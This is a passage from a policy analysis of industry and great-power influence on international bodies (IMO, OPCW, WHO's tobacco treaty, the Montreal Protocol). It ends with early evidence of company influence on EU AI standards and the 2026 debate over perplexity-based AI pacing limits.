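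The committee instead approved a three-page outline for a new package. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told members that it "is not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes several ways in which the outline is weaker than the framework. Ships would start with one target instead of two. A second would follow later, but the outline does not specify when, or how strict either target would be. A company that missed its target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return on the investment. A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option.

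Ships would have to comply from January 2030, two years later than under the framework. According to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work harder, and that the next talks, in April 2027, would use the new text. His concern is reasonable because governments have to enforce the rules in their own ports. But waiting for unity also rewards countries that refuse to compromise, and the framework's supporters had now made concessions twice to win over opponents.

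### Is it an unaccountable tax?

The American secretaries called the framework a global carbon tax "levied by an unaccountable UN organization". Forster (2026) makes a similar objection in *The UN's Global Carbon Tax on Shipping*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and says the money would go into a "slush fund". Zaritsky and Patrick think the United States objects less to taxing ships than to a tax its Treasury would neither collect nor spend.

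This argument has some force. Congress would not have approved the charge or decided how to spend the revenue. Changes to IMO's pollution treaty normally take effect automatically unless enough countries object, so a country can be bound by a rule it voted against. Staying outside would not help much, because other countries can inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those that don't comply. In November 2026 several delegations also argued that the pollution treaty doesn't allow mandatory contributions.

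On the other hand, governments would write the fund's rules. The United States had the same vote as every other country but walked out before the April 2025 decision. The cost to Americans would also be small, about $15 per person a year by 2030.

The United States also had a commercial interest. It is the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas, and DiBella insisted that any workable plan must count this fuel toward compliance. Zaritsky and Patrick estimate that counting it could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to American exporters. The American counterproposal, a voluntary reward scheme, would include natural gas, according to MarineLink's *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists* (2026). Concern about unaccountable taxes explains why the scheme is voluntary, but it doesn't explain the inclusion of gas.

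### When pressure becomes capture

Lobbyists try to persuade a government that a measure is bad, or offer it something in return for its vote. Coercion means threatening to punish a government for how it votes, so the government may oppose a measure it still thinks is good.

The line isn't always clear, because countries often warn each other about the consequences of a decision. One useful question is whether the threatened penalty responds to harm from the measure or to the vote itself. The American letter of April 2025 threatened to offset the framework's fees on American ships, which would be a response to harm from the measure. Banning a Jamaican negotiator from the United States would only punish him for how his country voted and frighten the next negotiator.

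Coercion also isn't always capture, since a powerful state could threaten others into following a body's mandate, as the countries that pushed for Pakistan's listing at FATF arguably did. IMO's mandate here is fairly specific. Its 2023 strategy calls for emissions at least 20 percent below their 2008 level by 2030, and UCL researchers estimated that the framework would achieve only 10 percent. Delaying and weakening the framework takes IMO even further from that goal.

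The American action and its intent are on record, and the threats continued into 2026, so the evidence of great-power capture is much stronger here than for Codex's ractopamine vote or FATF's lists. The main uncertainty is how many votes the threats changed. The United States hasn't captured IMO as a whole. It lost in April 2025, and according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), a majority of the countries that spoke at the November 2026 working group still supported the framework's design.

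### Companies in delegations and private ship registers

Shipping companies influence IMO much as food companies influence Codex. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap found that 31 percent of the countries at a recent meeting of IMO's environment committee had business representatives on their delegations.

Some countries go further and let a private company run their ship register. Every ship sails under a country's flag, and that country is responsible for enforcing IMO's rules on board, often through inspectors whom the shipowner pays. Owners can choose the flag, so registers compete for their fees. Companies based in Virginia run the registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the three largest in the world.

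The IMO's voting system gives more power to countries with large ship registers. Countries that together hold more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together hold more than 40 percent. This may be why DiBella concentrated on countries with large registers.

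But a private register doesn't determine a country's position. Liberia joined Saudi Arabia in calling for the delay in October 2025, while the Marshall Islands, threatened by rising seas, had proposed some of the highest carbon prices. Its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to the IMO himself in 2015 to demand an emissions target, when the register company's staff usually spoke for the country.

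The shipping industry as a whole did not want the framework to fail either. The International Chamber of Shipping, whose members control over 80 percent of the world's merchant fleet, had supported a levy and was disappointed by both delays. It had proposed starting at $20 a tonne, far below the $150 that Pacific islands wanted, and it hoped a global charge would replace regional ones. Some shipowners may have lobbied against the framework, but capture by the regulated industry is a poor explanation for what happened.

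### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW, based in The Hague, enforces the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Its inspectors visit chemical plants that could make weapons and check that countries destroy their stockpiles. In 2000, its members unanimously reappointed its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a year before his first term ended.

In early 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign, accusing him of financial mismanagement and ill-considered initiatives. He refused, and an American motion of no confidence failed in the OPCW's Executive Council in March. The United States then secured a special session of all member states. It paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget and said it would withhold its dues if Bustani stayed, according to a 2005 investigation by the Associated Press. On April 22 the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

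The decision required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so 37 votes would have been enough. The 48 countries that voted for dismissal were slightly fewer than half of those taking part and about a third of the OPCW's members. Like the adjournment at IMO, abstaining gave governments an easy way to avoid either supporting the United States or angering it.

Bustani believes the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the treaty. Membership would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country and could have weakened the American case for war. The timing fits his account, but the OPCW also had serious money problems, partly because members paid late. His plan probably would not have prevented the war, since the United States invaded even though United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles.

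In July 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful. It found that the members had given only vague reasons and had denied him a fair procedure. It also warned that international organizations would lose their independence if members could dismiss officials for political reasons. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary and €50,000 in further damages, but by then his successor had been in office for a year.

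This was a successful attack on the OPCW's independence, but there is little evidence that its later decisions favored the United States. The United States and Russia both missed the treaty's final 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles, and the OPCW let both continue without penalty. If this was favoritism, it was toward great powers in general. A later OPCW director-general may also have avoided annoying Washington in ways that left no record.

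### Russia and the inspectors

Russia's conflict with the OPCW grew out of the war in Syria, where its ally, the Syrian government, used chemical weapons. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW team to identify who was responsible. After the team blamed the government for a deadly sarin attack, Russia vetoed several attempts to renew its mandate, and the team closed in late 2017.

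The OPCW regained this function through a vote of its members, and Russia has no veto there. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. That November Russia opposed the budget for the team that would do this work, and lost by 99 to 27. The team has since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one on the town of Douma in April 2018.

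In the same month as the Douma attack, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters. They had parked a car full of electronic equipment nearby to break into its Wi-Fi network. The OPCW was about to send inspectors to Douma and had just confirmed which nerve agent had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and both cases mattered to Russia. The Dutch expelled the men, and Russia said they had been on a routine trip.

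Russia has also accused the OPCW of bowing to Western pressure. Two former inspectors disputed its finding on Douma, and Bustani, who had reason to take such complaints seriously given how he lost his job, has supported calls to hear them. But disagreement among inspectors does not by itself prove outside interference, and the later investigation considered other explanations for the attack and concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible.

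The OPCW continued its main work despite pressure from both countries. It inspected chemical plants, investigated attacks, and in 2023 confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles. It has less power to punish violations. Its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but stronger measures generally require action by the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

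### Which methods worked

Threatening member governments worked at the IMO because the opponents needed only a delay. A government could accept a delay without rejecting the framework, and the old rules stayed in force in the meantime. But the United States has to repeat the threats before every important meeting.

The more a country contributes to a body's budget, the more pressure it can apply by withholding money. Losing 22 percent of its budget could have crippled the OPCW, while Russia paid only around 3 percent and could do little more than vote against the budget. A body that limited any one country's share would be harder to threaten this way, though it might struggle to raise the rest of its budget.

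Removing the OPCW's head took only a few months and was permanent, even though it was illegal. Attacking the inspectors achieved the least. The Russian team was caught, and stolen files would not have changed the chemical evidence, because more than one independent laboratory analyzes the OPCW's samples.

A compute authority built on Buterin's design would be more exposed to hackers, because its signing keys would be much more valuable than an inspector's files. A state that wanted to stop the machines would only have to disable one of the three signing bodies. The people in charge of the keys would also need protection that applied before a dismissal took effect. Bustani waited almost 15 months for the ruling on his dismissal, and in that time a compute authority would have had to decide 64 times whether to sign.

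## Tobacco and ozone: bodies that resisted or reversed industry influence

International bodies sometimes overcome the influence of the industries they deal with, as bank supervisors partly did after the 2008 financial crisis. WHO and its members tried to do so by shutting tobacco companies out. The governments that protect the ozone layer succeeded with chemical industry engineers sitting on their expert panels.

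### What the tobacco companies' files revealed

In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette makers over the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion, and the lawsuits put millions of pages of company documents into public archives. WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, soon learned from an internal report that some of these documents described efforts to obstruct WHO's work. She asked four outside experts, led by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner, to investigate.

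The WHO report *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) describes a plan that Philip Morris executives drew up in Boca Raton, Florida, in November 1988. The plan listed 26 threats to the business, starting with WHO's tobacco program, and staff reported on their progress every two months.

Tobacco companies paid people who appeared independent. They secretly funded a temporary adviser to a WHO committee on pesticide safety. In 1990, an American lawyer who had attacked WHO's priorities in the press joined a committee of its regional office for the Americas. The files suggest he was billing British American Tobacco a monthly fee for at least part of his time there. The lawyer denied working for the industry, and an official at the regional office denied that the lawyer had any influence over its tobacco policy.

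The companies also used front groups. The International Tobacco Growers' Association claimed to represent farmers, but cigarette makers funded it and directed its work. One company document called it a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO". Lobbyists told governments of poor countries that smoking was a rich country's concern and that they would lose a valuable crop. The lobbyists had some success with this argument at FAO, the UN's food agency, which published reports that the industry quoted.

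Finally, the companies tried to reduce WHO's spending on tobacco control and spent millions of dollars on a campaign to stop or influence a study of passive smoking and lung cancer by WHO's cancer research agency.

Philip Morris and British American Tobacco said the inquiry had misrepresented their past activities, according to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*. But the files include plans, bills and progress reports, which are much better evidence of intent than scholars of capture usually get.

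The campaign's effect is less clear. Zeltner's committee found that some tactics had worked and others had failed, and in some cases it couldn't tell. Much of the evidence of success comes from people in the industry, who had reason to impress their bosses. WHO campaigned against smoking throughout, so the companies probably slowed it without capturing it.

### A treaty that keeps the industry at a distance

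WHO's members adopted a tobacco control treaty in 2003. It commits countries to measures such as advertising bans, health warnings and smoke-free public places, and about 90 percent of the world's countries have joined. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the treaty's members adopted in November 2008, start from the premise that the industry's interests and public health can't be reconciled. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, and in public where possible. They should refuse the companies' gifts, partnerships and draft laws. Governments should not put anyone who works for the industry on their delegations to treaty meetings, whereas food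 companies' employees regularly join delegations to Codex. The same rules apply to state-owned tobacco companies.

The industry's own papers help to justify refusing even voluntary agreements. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document showed that companies knew their voluntary marketing codes didn't work. They promoted the codes to keep binding laws away and gain access to governments.

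The rules have two weaknesses. The guidelines only encourage governments to follow them, and Article 5.3 ends with "in accordance with national law", which companies argue allows any lobbying that is legal in the country concerned.

### Do the rules work?

Governments have been slow to apply the guidelines. In *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022) cite an analysis that found countries had put only 16 percent of the recommendations into practice. They think the treaty has done much better at spreading the idea that tobacco companies have a fundamental conflict of interest. They also call the evidence that national measures work "limited".

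Some of that evidence comes from India, where states began adopting their own versions of Article 5.3 in 2015. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, held group discussions with 258 officials and campaigners in 17 states. Participants thought the policies had reduced visible interference and helped some agencies turn down industry money. This is mildly encouraging, but companies may simply have become more discreet. Fewer than half the states had an oversight committee that was meeting, and in nine of them hardly anyone outside the health department knew the policy existed.

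Campaign groups also publish an index that scores countries from 0 to 100 on tobacco industry interference, with higher scores meaning more interference. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 30 countries with the strength of their tobacco controls, measured on a scale from 6 to 29. A country with 10 more points on the interference index scored about 0.9 points lower on tobacco controls. Of the index's seven components, only the one for preventive measures, such as rules on disclosing meetings, had a statistically significant link of its own with the overall strength of controls.

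We would see this result if the rules worked, but also if governments that cared about smoking adopted both strict tobacco laws and strict rules on lobbying. A comparison of 30 countries can't separate the two explanations.

Between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the index, scores got worse in 46 countries and better in 34, according to Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025). New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd after a new government reversed its tobacco policies, according to Assunta and Dela Rosa's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025). Some New Zealand politicians interviewed by researchers didn't know about the treaty's requirement, according to Almeida's *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying* (2026). A rule like this evidently depends on whether the government in power wants to follow it.

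### Lobbying outside the conference hall

Treaty members normally meet every two years, and companies have kept trying to influence the meetings from outside. Arab News' *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty* (2017), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, draws on thousands of pages of leaked files. At the 2014 meeting in Moscow, Philip Morris International had a coordinating room with 42 seats. Its team numbered 33, while the treaty's secretariat had a staff of 19.

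An early draft at the Moscow meeting asked countries to support excluding tobacco from trade agreements, which companies had used to challenge anti-smoking laws. The final text only reminded countries that they could consider health when they negotiated such agreements. A Philip Morris executive called this "a tremendous outcome". But the meeting kept a recommended minimum tax of 70 percent, which the company had opposed. A Thai delegate who chaired many of the discussions said that countries had genuinely disagreed and that lobbying would not have decided the result.

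Two years later, near New Delhi, a Reuters reporter saw a senior Vietnamese delegate leave the conference center and climb into a van carrying a Philip Morris executive. The company confirmed meeting Vietnam's delegates and said this complied with Vietnamese law. It also said delegates were reluctant to meet it openly because campaigners would shame them. If so, the rules have made lobbying more awkward but harder to see.

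Another leak in 2023 suggests that lobbying had become difficult even for a company with these resources. Before the next meeting, in Panama, a Philip Morris vice president emailed staff asking for "any connection, any lead, whether political or technical" (Fortune, 2023). In the same email, the vice president wrote that the company was "not where we would like to be" on intelligence, positions and delegations, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 10 & MOP 3*. The vice president may have exaggerated the problem to motivate staff.

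Companies can influence negotiations through friendly officials without sending their own employees. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Delegations implicated in blocking WHO international negotiations* (2025) summarizes an investigation that concluded the Philippine delegation played a decisive part in paralyzing the Panama talks on new nicotine products. VERA Files reported that the country's next delegation included former senior officials of its National Tobacco Administration. The guidelines exclude people who work for the industry or to further its interests, but a government can easily say that an official who wants to protect tobacco farmers is doing neither.

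The latest meeting, in Geneva in November 2025, had similar problems. Honduras had invited British American Tobacco and Philip Morris to help coordinate its position beforehand, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*. Brazilian industry groups couldn't get into the sessions, so they met Brazil's ambassador to the UN in Geneva.

Countries agreed to consider tougher laws on the industry's liability and on pollution from tobacco products, but these decisions are not binding. A proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters failed. *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that countries debated e-cigarettes and other new products for many hours, then postponed the issue to the next meeting, in Armenia in 2027. Members traditionally decide by consensus, so a company can block a new rule with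 the support of only a few governments.

The companies also have a better argument on e-cigarettes than they had on cigarettes. Randomized trials show that e-cigarettes help some smokers quit, and a body that distrusts everything the industry says could reject good evidence because of who presents it. But the companies profit when teenagers take up vaping, and health officials can get the trial results from independent researchers.

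Even so, the industry has not captured the treaty. Georgetown University researchers estimated that measures recommended by WHO led 53 million people in 88 countries to stop smoking between 2007 and 2014, according to Reuters.

### Engineers on the ozone panels

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science for years. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998.

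The protocol also requires regular reviews of the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. For the technology reviews, governments nominate experts to a central panel and to specialist committees on subjects such as refrigeration, solvents and fire-fighting chemicals. Many of these experts have worked for companies that made or used ozone-depleting chemicals. They serve as individuals, may not take instructions from their employers or governments, and must disclose their interests.

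The panels report on what is technically possible and what it would cost, and governments then decide what to require. In 1989 the first technology panel concluded that countries could eliminate at least 95 percent of the main CFCs by 2000. Edward Parson's 2003 history of the protocol, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives these panels much of the credit for how quickly the later cuts came.

Companies that used CFCs were especially valuable committee members, because they wanted to know what would work and had no reason to protect the producers' sales. Electronics makers cleaned circuit boards with a CFC that many people considered irreplaceable. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent made from citrus fruit could do much of this cleaning, and other manufacturers found ways of soldering that needed no cleaning at all. If an engineer told a committee that electronics makers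 could not do without the CFC, another member might already be working without it.

The panels also had blind spots. Chemical producers promoted substitutes they could make themselves, some of which still slightly damaged the ozone layer or strongly warmed the climate. Greenpeace helped an East German factory build a refrigerator that used ordinary hydrocarbons, which larger manufacturers had dismissed as too flammable. Such refrigerators are now common in much of the world.

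### Why producers came to support limits

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, opposed regulation for more than a decade before it supported international limits in 1986. It expected substitutes to cost more than CFCs, which meant few customers would buy them while CFCs were still for sale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells 100 million kilograms of CFCs a year at a profit of 10 cents per kilogram, or $10 million in total. It could earn 50 cents per kilogram on a substitute, but customers would need only 60 million kilograms because they would use the more expensive chemical carefully. The company would then earn $30 million, but only if customers couldn't keep buying CFCs from someone else. A limit on CFCs would therefore triple the company's profit, as long as it also applied to foreign competitors.

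That last condition mattered to American producers. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and an environmental group had sued the government to force further action. If the United States was going to regulate anyway, its producers were better off if Europe did too. European producers suspected that the Americans had substitutes ready and wanted to use the treaty to take their customers.

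DuPont seems to have changed its position on CFCs because of new evidence. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut. Later that month, after a large scientific review found that ozone had fallen over populated areas too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of a market for substitutes must have made the decision easier, but profit does not fully explain it, since CFCs were only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales and the company did not yet have substitutes in commercial production.

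### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

Governments can use an "adjustment" to deepen or speed up cuts to chemicals that the protocol already covers. They try to reach consensus first, but if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. An adjustment binds every party about six months after official notification, and no legislature has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

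In 1990 governments replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 in rich countries, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries got more time and a fund to help them pay for the change. By comparison, the tobacco treaty's members have repeatedly postponed their decision on new products.

Independent measurements also made cheating harder. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after China took action. The world has eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

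### The methyl bromide exemptions

The same system worked much less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Rich countries agreed in 1997 to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical uses". A use qualified if losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The country asking for the exemption first judged whether the use met both conditions. The protocol's methyl bromide committee then reviewed the request, and the parties agreed on an amount or voted on it.

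In the late 1990s the committee identified technical alternatives for more than 90 percent of the uses it examined. But American growers argued that these alternatives cost too much or didn't work in their soil, and that Mexican farmers could keep using the gas for ten more years. The US government took up their argument. Talks in Nairobi in 2003 broke down over the exemptions, and governments had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following year.

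Methyl bromide use was supposed to end in 2005, but the United States got permission to use more than a third of its 1991 amount that year, part of which had to come from stockpiles. This exemption was larger than all other countries' exemptions combined. In 2006, an American appeals court ruled that the parties' limits on these exemptions were not enforceable in American courts.

No single substitute did everything that methyl bromide did, so the growers had a real problem. Methyl iodide was a promising candidate, but it was so toxic that its maker withdrew it from the American market in 2012 after protests. Still, soil conditions alone do not easily explain the gap between the committee's earlier findings and the amount requested. The case comes fairly close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, because the growers' action is on record and the exemptions delayed a public benefit.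 It was also temporary, since the American exemptions shrank almost every year and ended after 2016, though a separate exemption for treating traded goods against pests has no end date.

### Excluding companies or including them

WHO could exclude tobacco companies because it needed very little from them. Doctors and statisticians can study smoking without the industry's help, and the aim is for people to buy less tobacco. Governments couldn't have excluded industry when replacing CFCs, because they needed companies to redesign the world's refrigerators.

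Including companies worked because their engineers had reasons to be honest. Rivals and customers could contradict them, and a company that admitted a cut was possible might sell the equipment needed to make it. Governments also offered exemptions for essential uses, such as inhalers for asthma, so patients would not lose their medicine if an expert was too optimistic about a cut. Growers who used methyl bromide turned a similar exemption to their advantage.

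Neither approach stops companies from working through their own governments, as tobacco companies tried to do in Honduras and strawberry growers did in the United States.

### What a body can arrange for itself

| Condition | Tobacco | Ozone | Could a body create it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed company documents | Decisive | Minor | Partly |
| Organized opponents | Strong | Strong | Partly |
| Rival firms with different interests | Weak | Strong for CFCs, weak for methyl bromide | Partly |
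| Available substitutes | Little help | Strong for CFCs, weak for methyl bromide | Mostly luck |
| Backing from strong states | Mixed | Strong for CFCs, weak for methyl bromide | Mostly luck |

WHO was lucky to get the tobacco files, because it had no power to demand them and relied on American courts to force their release. A new body could require companies to keep certain records and hand them over as a condition of approval. A compute authority could ask for the results of all of an AI company's internal safety tests, including those that went badly, and governments could protect employees who report that any are missing. This would probably reveal less than a lawsuit, since people write more carefully when they expect a regulator to read their records.

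A body can give critics early access to drafts, pay for poorer groups to attend and publish who met whom, though it can't create a public movement. It can also choose panel members from customers and competitors as well as from the leading producers, but it can't make those companies disagree. For example, in 2012 four large cigarette makers formed a working group to oppose proposals on tobacco tax, although they competed for the same smokers.

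Whether substitutes are available depends mainly on chemistry and cost, though a firm deadline gives companies a reason to look for them. Cigarette makers now sell e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, but this has mostly led them to fight for lenient rules on those products rather than strict limits on cigarettes.

The support of powerful states is the hardest condition to arrange. The United States helped lead the campaign against CFCs when its largest producer had come to accept international limits. Less than twenty years later, under the same treaty and with the same kind of expert committee, the United States used its influence so that its strawberry growers could keep using methyl bromide.

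## AI standards and safety proposals: early evidence of company influence

The engineers on the ozone panels only advised governments, but AI companies help write Europe's technical standards for AI. A private committee drafts the standards, and the European Commission decides whether to accept them.

The standards support the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Providers must reduce the risks to people's health, safety and rights to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't define "acceptable". The European Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details, and they gave the job to their joint committee, JTC 21.

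### How a private standard gains legal force

When JTC 21 finishes a standard, the European Commission checks whether it reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. The law then presumes that a company following the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

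Suppose a company sells hiring software that is slightly biased against older applicants. It can ignore the standard and make its own case that the remaining bias is acceptable, but a regulator might disagree. Following the standard is much safer, so most companies probably will. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance. A weak standard could therefore weaken the law without any legislator voting to change it.

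Deciding how much bias is acceptable requires value judgments as well as engineering. According to *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, standards bodies can either answer such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek agreement among groups with opposing interests, which may be impossible.

### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 publishes no list of its members. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whom others described as members, and found 143 (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 worked for universities or think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups.

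The count is incomplete because the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could range from 39 percent (if none of the 57 uncounted experts belonged to either) to 68 percent (if all of them did). Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership online. That seems too confident, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee.

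The European Commission at first accepted the main finding, telling the group that industry was still the majority and that technical standards need industry's input. But a year later, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it cited a 2025 survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be roughly right. A self-employed consultant might count as an independent in the survey and as industry in the campaigners' count. A trade union confederation leads the task group that ran the survey, so the survey is unlikely to have been biased in favor of industry. But the results are on an internal platform, and the Commission gave neither a breakdown nor a response rate in its reply.

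Headcounts may not matter much. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company can join the body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled people from seven countries making the same point, and said, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Participants in a JTC 21 meeting hear only a speaker's name and country, not the speaker's employer. 3GPP, by contrast, caps the votes of a single corporate group.

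The EU pays four organizations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work. They have no vote, though the one for small businesses leads the working group that drafts some of the most important AI standards.

### An argument over the meaning of risk

The best evidence of what companies wanted, and whether they got it, concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 said that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. Adoption would have saved them money by letting them follow one standard everywhere.

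The international standard treats risk as risk to the organization, whereas the AI Act covers risk to people, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program. Under the standard, such a program is a problem for the company selling it mainly because of possible lawsuits and lost customers, which the company could weigh against its profit from sales.

The companies lost this argument when the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote a European one, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it became applicable on October 14 after the Commission published its decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

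But the argument had delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that companies caused such delays on purpose, though its report offers no proof. To have the standards ready by the end of 2026, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The arrangement also favors organizations that could already afford to take part. The slow progress also prompted calls to postpone parts of the Act, which would benefit companies that found its requirements expensive.

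On November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission reviews the standards' substance meaningfully, but urges it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. That result is fair on the available evidence, because companies have a lot of influence at JTC 21, but a public authority overruled them in the best-documented dispute.

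### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU started with a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations expressed interest in taking part, and independent academics chaired the drafting groups. But model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that this helped large technology companies weaken the code.

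The code's list of systemic risks changed in a way that fits that argument. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination. The final code of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Companies must still consider risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over how. The workshops may not have caused this change, since some safety researchers also wanted the code to focus on catastrophes.

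Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted in the code.

### From lobbying to setting the agenda

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The most often mentioned channel of industry influence was agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, which came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

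Those are expert opinions, and they don't measure how much influence companies had. Lobbying disclosures are more objective but miss most of these channels, such as publishing a graph that others then debate. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI published such a graph in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and agree on shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each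 increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can*).

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always one in four, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If p is always one in two, the perplexity is 2. Lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That is a perplexity of about 2.7.

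Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss alone would be a poor limit.

A limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practice tasks such as writing code and are rewarded for doing well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives these figures.

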